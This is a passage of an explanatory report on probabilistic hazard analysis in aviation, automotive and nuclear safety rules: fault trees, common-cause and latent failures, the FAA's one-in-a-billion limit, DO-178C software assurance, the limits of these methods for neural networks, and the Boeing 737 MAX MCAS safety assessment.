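# Probabilistic hazard analysis in aviation, car and nuclear safety rules, and how far it carries over to learned AI components

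## Hazards, failure rates and software errors: the basic ideas

Probabilistic hazard analysis is a set of engineering methods for working out how a machine could hurt people, how often each kind of accident would happen, and how bad it would be. Aviation and nuclear regulators rely on these methods, and carmakers use related ones for the electronics in road vehicles. They suit parts that wear out, such as pumps and relays, because engineers can count how often those parts fail. Software does not wear out, so the same industries developed another kind of evidence for it. Neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data, fit neither approach well, and regulators now have to decide how far the older methods can apply to them.

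### Risk, hazard, failure and harm

A widely used definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each possible accident gives one line of answers, a triplet of scenario *s*, likelihood *p* and consequence *x*. The risk is the complete list:

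R = { ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩ }, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick call the common shorthand for this, "risk is probability times consequence", misleading. Suppose one accident kills a single person and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, while another kills a thousand people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Multiplication gives 0.01 expected deaths a year for both, although few regulators would treat them alike. The list preserves the difference because it records each accident's probability and consequence separately.

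Kaplan and Garrick explain hazard with the example of an ocean, which is a source of danger whether or not anybody sails on it. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one, because the ship is a safeguard against the hazard. Harm is the injury or damage that follows when the safeguards fail.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on analysing airliner systems, defines a failure as an occurrence that prevents a part from working as intended, whether the part stops working or does the wrong thing. A leaking brake line is a failure, the car that cannot stop in traffic is a hazard, and the pedestrian's broken leg is the harm. Many failures, such as a dead reading lamp, create no hazard. A hazard can also arise when nothing is broken, as when low sun blinds a working camera.

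A list of scenarios can leave out those that nobody thought of. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents worried about the scenarios it had missed, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet. That is substantial evidence for a low probability after decades of service, but very little evidence for a new kind of machine.

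They also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the number of pump failures in a given number of hours. They use probability to mean a degree of confidence, which a person can have about an event that has never occurred. Real analyses combine the two in the same calculation. The failure rate of a relay may come from data on thousands of relays in service, while the chance that one fire reaches both sets of cables may be an engineer's judgement.

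### A fault tree with two channels

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a vehicle might have two brake controllers, called channels A and B, either of which can stop it alone. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) per hour, and the unwanted event is the loss of both during a one-hour trip.

At the top of the tree stands "both channels lost". Beneath it is an AND gate, a symbol meaning that everything below must happen, and beneath the gate stand "A fails" and "B fails". If the two failures are independent, the analyst multiplies:

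10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is one trip in ten billion, which no test programme could confirm directly. It comes entirely from the two channel rates and the assumption of independence.

Now let 1% of each channel's failures come from something that strikes both at once, such as water in a shared compartment. The tree needs an OR gate at the top, meaning that any one branch is enough: either A and B fail separately, or one event takes out both. For rare events the analyst adds the branches of an OR gate:

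(0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is a thousand times worse than if the channels failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared branch. A third identical channel would cut the independent branch to about 10⁻¹⁵ but leave the total at 10⁻⁷ if the water reached that channel too. Making every channel ten times more reliable would improve the total only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. The shared branch would be no larger than the independent one only if shared causes accounted for no more than about 1 in 100,000 of each channel's failures.

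A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason. The sum above uses the beta factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its handbook for risk analysts. The model divides a part's failure probability Q into an independent portion, (1 − β)Q, and a shared portion, βQ, and assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. Reactor owners mostly use more detailed versions, which also allow for two parts out of three failing together. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, uses the term "dependent failures" for those whose joint probability can't be found by simply multiplying their individual probabilities, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*.

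The 1% assumption is plausible. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1.07% of failure events in motor-driven pumps at nuclear plants disable two pumps together. The share is about 3.5% for failures due to the environment, such as heat or debris, 1.9% for those due to human action and 1.5% for those due to design. These estimates are getting harder to make because the database behind them holds about 33 common-cause events a year for 1997–2001 but about 3 a year for 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues consider this shortage one of the biggest problems for future updates.

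Because so much depends on independence, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Its guidance describes three searches for hidden dependencies. Analysts check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could hit several systems. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could be present in every channel.

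The multiplication can also give the wrong answer when a failure is latent, meaning that nobody is alerted when it happens. Suppose channel B can fail silently and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that B has already failed is roughly 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1 in 100. The chance of losing both channels on the last trip before the check is then about 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. This is again a thousand times higher than the first answer, but here there is no common cause.

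### An event tree

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with an event and following it forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. In a 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC illustrates this with a parachute jump, where the jump is the starting event and the main and reserve parachutes are the safeguards. The probabilities below are invented, with each parachute failing once in a thousand uses.

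| Main parachute | Reserve parachute | Outcome | Probability per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Jumper floats down | 0.999 |
| Fails | Works | Jumper floats down | 0.000999 |
| Fails | Fails | Jumper dies | 0.000001 |

Each row of the finished tree is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Fault trees supply the branch probabilities. In the NRC's drawing, the fault tree below "reserve chute fails" shows causes such as a tangled parachute, a broken rip cord and a dead battery.

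The figure for the reserve must be its chance of failing *given that the main parachute has failed*. If one tired person packed both, that chance may be far higher than one in a thousand, which would also raise the figure in the last row.

### Why software has no ordinary failure rate

Engineers can obtain a rate like the channel's 10⁻⁵ per hour by counting failures. If they run 10,000 relays for 1,000 hours each and 100 break, the rate is 100 failures in ten million relay-hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. No one can predict which relay will fail next, but the rate over many relays is fairly steady under similar conditions. Such failures are called random hardware failures. Even for these, the FAA warns that data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it expects analysts to allow for that conservatively.

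Unlike a random hardware failure, a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first day. It does not get worse with age. If code divides by the difference between two sensor readings and crashes when they are equal, every copy will crash whenever the readings match. Running 10,000 copies on the same inputs therefore yields no more information than running one. Engineers call this a systematic error, and hardware can have one too, from a wrong drawing or a badly chosen material. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers both systematic failures and random hardware failures.

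Redundancy protects well against random failures but poorly against systematic errors. If both brake controllers run the same program and receive the same readings, a software error that crashes one also crashes the other. For that error, the shared portion of failures in the beta factor model is close to 100%, so the second channel adds almost no protection.

We may still be able to assign a probability to software failure, since the situations that trigger software errors arise more or less at random. Engineers disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about how much testing could support such a number. The FAA sets numerical targets, including the well-known one in a billion per flight hour, only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

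### Development assurance

The FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple equipment. For complex systems, it notes that engineers may be unable to list all the possible states, or may face too many tests to carry out. Testing every input to find a program's errors can be impractical even for a single function. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, which would take more than 580,000 years to test at a million per second.

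Development assurance is all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Developers write down what the system must do, including requirements that exist only for safety. They check that these requirements are complete and correct (validation), then that the design meets them (verification) and that a fault in one part cannot spread to the rest. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. Aviation grades the rigour in development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E, and ISO 26262 has its own grades for cars.

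Software assurance produces a record of work done and errors removed. Nobody can convert that record into failures per hour, so it supplements the fault tree but does not supply a number for it. Assurance also depends heavily on the written requirements, because a program can meet a wrong requirement perfectly and still be dangerous.

### What changes with a learned component

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers show it many labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

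Developers can write a requirement for a whole learned component, such as "detect pedestrians within 50 metres". They do not write one for a person pushing a bicycle or a child half hidden by a bin, and no identifiable part of the network handles either case. Conventional verification takes each requirement and checks the piece of design that implements it, but most of a learned component's behaviour has no written requirement and no identifiable piece of design to check. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in large AI models, whose developers have no complete blueprint of the system's internal logic because it was determined by training rather than by a designer.

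The network's errors also depend on the data it receives in use. Developers can measure a real error frequency by running the network on a test set and counting its mistakes, but that frequency applies only to that mixture of images. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at night. On a test set with 5% night images, it misses about 0.35% of pedestrians. In a fleet that drives half its hours in the dark, the same network misses about 2.6%, more than seven times as many. A pump's failure rate also varies with its surroundings, but engineers generally know which conditions matter and can measure them. For a network, the condition that matters may be one that nobody thought to record. Touzet and colleagues make the related point that observing an advanced AI model in the laboratory is unlikely to settle how it will behave elsewhere.

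### Laws, guidance and voluntary standards

Safety rules differ in legal force. Laws and regulations are binding. For example, Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations requires, among other things, that no single failure of an airliner's systems can cause a catastrophe, and the manufacturer must show that its design complies.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* circular describes one way to comply with the regulation. The FAA states that the circular does not have the force of law, that using it is voluntary, and that the agency will consider other methods. The word "must" in the circular applies only to applicants who have chosen its method. The FAA may still ask these applicants for more evidence if it learns that the method would not make a particular design comply.

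A voluntary standard comes from an industry or standards body. The FAA's circular cites several, including ARP 4754 for developing aircraft systems and DO-178 for their software. It recognises their methods but does not require anyone to use them. A company that follows a familiar standard has less to explain than one that uses its own method. ISO 26262 is also voluntary, and carmakers have to follow it only if a legislature, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

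## The FAA's rule for airliner systems and the one-in-a-billion figure

The US federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 applies to nearly all the equipment on an airliner, from flight controls to coffee makers. A manufacturer has to show that a new design complies before the FAA will certify it. The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024.

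The central paragraph, 25.1309(b), deals with failure conditions. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of every airspeed display, whatever broken part or mistake lies behind it. The paragraph sets these limits:

- A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.
- A hazardous failure condition must be "extremely remote".
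- A major failure condition must be "remote".

The regulation defines these terms in section 25.4 without giving numbers. An extremely improbable condition, for instance, is one that nobody expects to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers are in AC 25.1309-1B, the *System Design and Analysis* circular that accompanies the rule.

### Five classes of severity

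The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives an average probability per flight hour for four of them.

| Class | Typical effect | Term | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³, for reference only |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
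| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, pilots overloaded, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The average is the number of times analysts expect the condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flying hours. If a fleet has 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, the total is 60 million hours, and a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. One in a billion per hour therefore corresponds to "not expected in the life of the fleet".

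If a failure is dangerous only during a short part of the flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, and analysts may not average the risk over the flight's hours. Averaging would make the same failure look ten times rarer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight.

The limits are also approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated value of up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

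The choice of class matters because each step up from major cuts the allowed probability a hundredfold. The border between hazardous and catastrophic is partly a matter of judgement. The FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple fatalities", but a hazardous condition may also kill "a relatively small number" of people other than the pilots. During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing established practice and consistency with the European rules. Manufacturers objected to a draft note that would have defined a "small number" as one, and the FAA removed it. The FAA accepts that applicants have drawn this line differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people aboard and fleet size.

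### No single failure may be catastrophic

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies regardless of probability. A design does not comply if one broken bolt could bring the aircraft down, even if the manufacturer calculates that the bolt will break only once in a trillion hours. The FAA tells applicants to assume that any single component or connection will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is.

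The FAA accidentally dropped this requirement from the section in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it, and the 2024 amendment restored the written requirement.

The ban makes sense because no manufacturer can test a part for long enough to show directly that it fails less than once in a billion hours. On a one-hour flight, however, the probability of two independent parts both failing is about 10⁻⁹ if each has a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and service records can support a figure of that size. The ban therefore forces designers to rely on combinations of moderately reliable parts, and on evidence that those parts are independent.

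The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude they would not happen. Applicants may not use a probability calculation to make that case.

A single failure that becomes catastrophic only in certain weather, or during another outside event, is generally unacceptable too. The FAA makes an exception if the event is extremely remote. It also makes a limited allowance for systems such as cargo-hold fire protection, which may have no backup. A single failure may disable that protection if the loss meets the standard for a major condition. The circular gives the probability of a cargo fire as 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

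Such figures for outside events can greatly change the result of an analysis. For flight conditions that require a stall warning (an alert that the wings are about to lose lift), the circular lists a probability of 1 in 100 flights, from observation in service, and another of 4 in a million, from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Multiplying by the second figure gives a result 2,500 times lower than multiplying by the first.

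### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA gives its history in an appendix to the circular. The British Civil Aviation Authority started from the rate of severe accidents at the time and divided it twice:

- Severe accidents from all causes: about 1 per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour
- Share due to aircraft systems: about a tenth, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour
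- Share for each catastrophic failure condition, assuming 100 of them: 10⁻⁹ per hour

The share of one tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 was an assumption made for convenience. The Concorde standard had set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together, but none for each condition. Checking the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the Authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA adopted the British approach in its first circular on the subject, in 1982.

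The current circular does not limit the total probability of all catastrophic conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the entire severe accident rate that the Authority started from. The total would be lower if many of the conditions were well below their limits, but an applicant does not have to calculate it.

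The FAA warns that these values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft certified this way have had an acceptable safety record in service. That record results from fail-safe design, engineering judgement and calculation together, so one cannot tell from it how much the values contributed.

Meeting 10⁻⁹ is also not enough for compliance. If relevant experience indicates that a condition can occur, a low calculated probability does not make it extremely improbable. The FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself because the data and assumptions are uncertain. For a very simple and conventional installation, experienced engineers may be able to justify "extremely improbable" without a calculation, based on the degree of redundancy, the separation between channels and the reliability record of the technology.

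### Failures that nobody notices

A design can meet a limit on average risk even if a small number of flights are very dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a lock has broken without warning and a valve opens by mistake. If the chance that the lock is already broken is one in a million, and the valve opens by mistake once in 1,000 hours, the average probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. But an aircraft flying with a broken lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour.

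The main change in the 2024 amendment was tighter control of such latent failures. The FAA cites the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, which involved a thrust reverser. This device redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. One latent failure and one further failure were enough to cause the crash. Regulators then required a third lock on the reverser, so that it would take three failures to cause a catastrophe.

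The first of the new requirements covers every "significant" latent failure, meaning one that could combine with other specific failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Designers must eliminate these failures as far as is practical. If eliminating one is not practical, they must minimise how long it can go unnoticed. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions even with the latent failure already present.

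The FAA accepts the following test as one way to show that the time is short enough:

failure rate × exposure time ≤ 1/1000

Exposure time is the time between one moment when the part is known to be working and the next. A pressure switch that fails silently at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour needs checking at least every 500 hours. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring that alerts the pilots. If that is impractical, it prefers frequent checks, such as a power-on self-test, to scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

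The agency had proposed to make this test binding for all significant latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the test would apply even where a catastrophe required four or five separate failures. The FAA moved the test from the regulation to the circular.

The regulation is stricter when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must then show three things:

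- Adding further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical.
- Once a latent failure has occurred, the probability of catastrophe from all the remaining active failures is remote, which the circular puts at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- For each active failure, the latent failures that could combine with it have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

The 1/1000 in the last condition is the only probability figure in the text of 25.1309. All three conditions apply in addition to the limit of 10⁻⁹, so a design that only just meets one condition has to do better than the minimum on another. If the latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, the active failure can occur at most about once in a million hours. If the active failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure can have a probability of at most 1/10,000.

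### A design that meets 10⁻⁹ and still fails

The FAA illustrates these tests with a fault tree for an unnamed catastrophic condition on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Seven combinations of failures can cause the condition. In the table, A stands for an active failure, which is apparent when it happens, and L for a latent one.

| Combination | Rate of active failure per hour | Probability of latent failure (rate × hours between checks) | Contribution per flight hour |
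|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A2 and L3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A3 and L4 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ × 10 = 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Two other combinations | – | – | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last row contains one pair of active failures and one set of three failures, neither of which falls under the special rule for two failures. The contributions add up to about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so the design meets the limit of 10⁻⁹.

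It fails the latent-failure tests in two places. L1's probability reaches 4 in 1,000 by the end of its 1,000-hour check interval, four times the legal maximum. Mechanics could solve this by checking the part every 250 hours.

L3 is a harder problem. The analyst has to assume that it has already failed, in which case either A2 or A4 would cause the catastrophe. Their rates add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds 10⁻⁵ even with the FAA's tolerance of a factor of two. Checking L3 more often would not help, because the analyst already assumes it has failed. The designers would have to make A2 and A4 rarer or add another safeguard, like the third lock on the thrust reverser.

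### From functional hazard assessment to system safety assessment

The fault tree comes partway through a longer process. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft as a whole, including how engineers validate requirements and verify the design. It refers readers to a companion document, ARP4761A, for the safety analysis. The FAA outlines the same process in its circular.

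Early in the project, engineers carry out a **functional hazard assessment**. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems are supposed to do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and put each result into one of the five classes. They study functions at this stage and parts later. For example, a system that warns of sudden wind changes ahead may have very complicated software, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to the pilots: it can give false alerts, give misleading information or stop predicting. Engineers also have to consider functions together, because several conditions that are minor or major separately may be catastrophic in combination.

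A thrust reverser, for example, slows the aircraft on the ground. It can fail by not deploying after landing or by deploying in flight. For deployment in flight, the FAA lets a manufacturer either show that the aircraft would remain controllable, or assume that it would not and show that the deployment meets the requirements for a catastrophic condition.

One commenter opposed this second option and cited three recent events as deployments. The FAA replied that those cases involved component failures or false indications and that no reverser had deployed. After the comment period closed, a reverser on a FedEx MD-11 deployed in flight on 21 June 2023. Boeing had shown that the MD-11 was controllable in parts of its flight envelope and had relied on a reliability analysis for the rest.

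**Preliminary system safety assessment.** Engineers next check whether the proposed design can meet the targets. They draw fault trees, look for single causes that could make several parts fail together, and write safety requirements for the parts. For a reverser with two locks, a fault tree would show whether a hidden failure of one lock could leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. At this stage, they could still add a third lock fairly cheaply.

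Analysts also work upwards from the parts, in a failure modes and effects analysis. For each part, they ask how it could fail and what the failure would do to the system and the aircraft. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can do this exhaustively for every element of modern microelectronics. Instead, they can examine larger functional blocks and compensate with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure of a block leads to the condition they are studying.

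Once the design is complete, engineers carry out a **system safety assessment** to check that it meets the requirements. Each system usually has its own assessment, which records the failure rates and their sources, the reasons for each severity class, the precautions against failures with a common cause, and any action by pilots or mechanics that the analysis relies on. Engineers then examine all the systems together in a final aircraft safety assessment.

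Some of the maintenance assumed in these calculations becomes compulsory. If the probability of a latent failure depends on a check every 250 hours, the manufacturer may have to make that check a "certification maintenance requirement", which goes into the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The FAA illustrates why such tasks matter with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed on 31 January 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard. A jackscrew assembly that controlled the aircraft's pitch had worn out because it was not lubricated enough.

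### What gets no number

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. Applicants instead consult pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, who judge whether the crew would recognise a problem and could reasonably be expected to respond in time. They may confirm this in a simulator or in flight. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis treats the crew's action as successful, which amounts to giving the pilots' mistake a probability of zero in a fault tree. If the specialists are not satisfied, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

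The resulting figure therefore depends on a judgement that is not visible in the number itself, and in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX such a judgement was badly wrong. The FAA also expects applicants to consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all. The 2024 circular follows Congress's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

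The FAA also requires no probability calculation for some equipment problems. It exempted jammed flight controls from 25.1309(b) because it considered numerical probabilities impractical for them. A separate rule requires the aircraft to be able to keep flying and land safely after a control jams in any position it normally reaches. The agency also exempted certain evacuation equipment, because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate their probability. In both cases, specific design requirements replace the calculation.

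The analysis also includes no probability for software errors. The FAA does not class errors as failures, although it recognises that they can cause failures, and for complex systems it accepts development assurance instead of a probability.

### Software levels and what level A demands

RTCA, a US standards organisation, publishes DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations. DO-178C assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for conditions with no safety effect.

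Each level from A to D has a list of objectives, and developers must produce evidence that they have met all of them. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Developers must meet 30 of the level A objectives "with independence", which generally means that someone other than the person who produced the work checks it.

Developers have to trace each requirement for the aircraft system down through the software requirements and the design to the code. They write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. They then measure how much of the program those tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. The measure gets stricter as the level rises:

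- At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program.
- At level B, every decision in the program must also come out both true and false.
- At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is called modified condition/decision coverage.

For example, a program might allow the thrust reverser to deploy if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning, and the pilot has pulled the lever. This is one decision with three conditions. Four tests are enough for level A:

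| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Lever pulled | Reverser may deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is weight on the wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. The outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 4 would be enough for level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. However, if the programmer had forgotten to include the spinning wheels, tests 1 and 4 would miss the mistake because the wheels are not spinning in either, while test 3 would reveal it.

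A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but this method can need as few as 11 tests. If the tests leave some code unexercised, developers have to find out why. They may have left out a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose, in which case they remove it. At level A, they must also verify any machine code added by the compiler that they cannot trace to the source program.

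This work can show that a program meets its requirements and that little of it is untested. DO-178C attaches no probability to any level, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Structural coverage would show much less about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers rather than on decisions in the code. This is one of the obstacles to approving neural networks for the cockpit.

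The same standard applies to later changes. The FAA expects developers who modify approved software to analyse the effects of the change and use that analysis to decide what to verify again. Before reusing older software, they must also review its service history and plan how to resolve any safety-related problems.

### Which documents are binding

| Document | Legal force |
|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1309 and the definitions in 25.4 | Binding regulation |
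| AC 25.1309-1B on system safety, AC 20-174 on aircraft development, AC 20-115D on software | Official guidance |
| ARP4754B and ARP4761A from SAE International, DO-178C from RTCA | Voluntary industry standards |

The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe is therefore law, while the figure of 10⁻⁹ is guidance. The 1/1000 limit is law for catastrophes that just two failures can cause, one of which may be latent, and guidance for other latent failures.

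Once an applicant chooses a voluntary method, it becomes harder to depart from. A company that uses the software circular must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), applicants propose development assurance levels for functions and equipment in a certification plan, and the FAA must agree to the plan. AMC 20-115D, the equivalent software guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2017), is also optional, but an alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval.

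The FAA does not always update its guidance when a standard is revised. Its 2011 circular recognises ARP4754A, the 2010 edition, and the FAA still listed that circular as active in February 2026. In its 2024 circular on system safety, the FAA asks applicants to use the latest version, ARP4754B.

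## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment built on wrong assumptions

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing had foreseen that the software might act when it should not, but rated that failure "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

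### What MCAS did and why it used one sensor

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, Boeing found early on that the new engines pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail.

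MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had built MCAS into the existing speed trim system, which had a single channel. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reviewed the certification as the Joint Authorities Technical Review. They reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings and lacked a limit on its authority that matched its hazard class.

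The rules for certifying a modified aircraft, which cover each change and whatever it affects, also drew attention away from the sensors. Boeing had not altered the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the rules' scope even though MCAS depended on them. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA did ask colleagues in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

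Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds, but flight tests revealed unacceptable stall behaviour at low speeds. In March 2016, the programme's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the largest single movement had grown from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did not update its written safety analysis when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class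 had not changed. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign later told House investigators that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### How a dangerous failure became a "major" one

The FAA's limit for a major failure condition is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. A system whose failure is classified as major can therefore depend on one sensor if that sensor is reliable enough. Boeing's choice of the major classification removed the main reason to add a second sensor.

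Boeing justified the class with assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models. It assumed they would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also expected them to "re-trim" immediately, meaning reset the stabiliser so that they no longer had to pull on the control column. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim motor. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

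FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before the pilot responded was:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing considered this easy to overcome. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance, whose three-second figure went back to at least 1968. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it.

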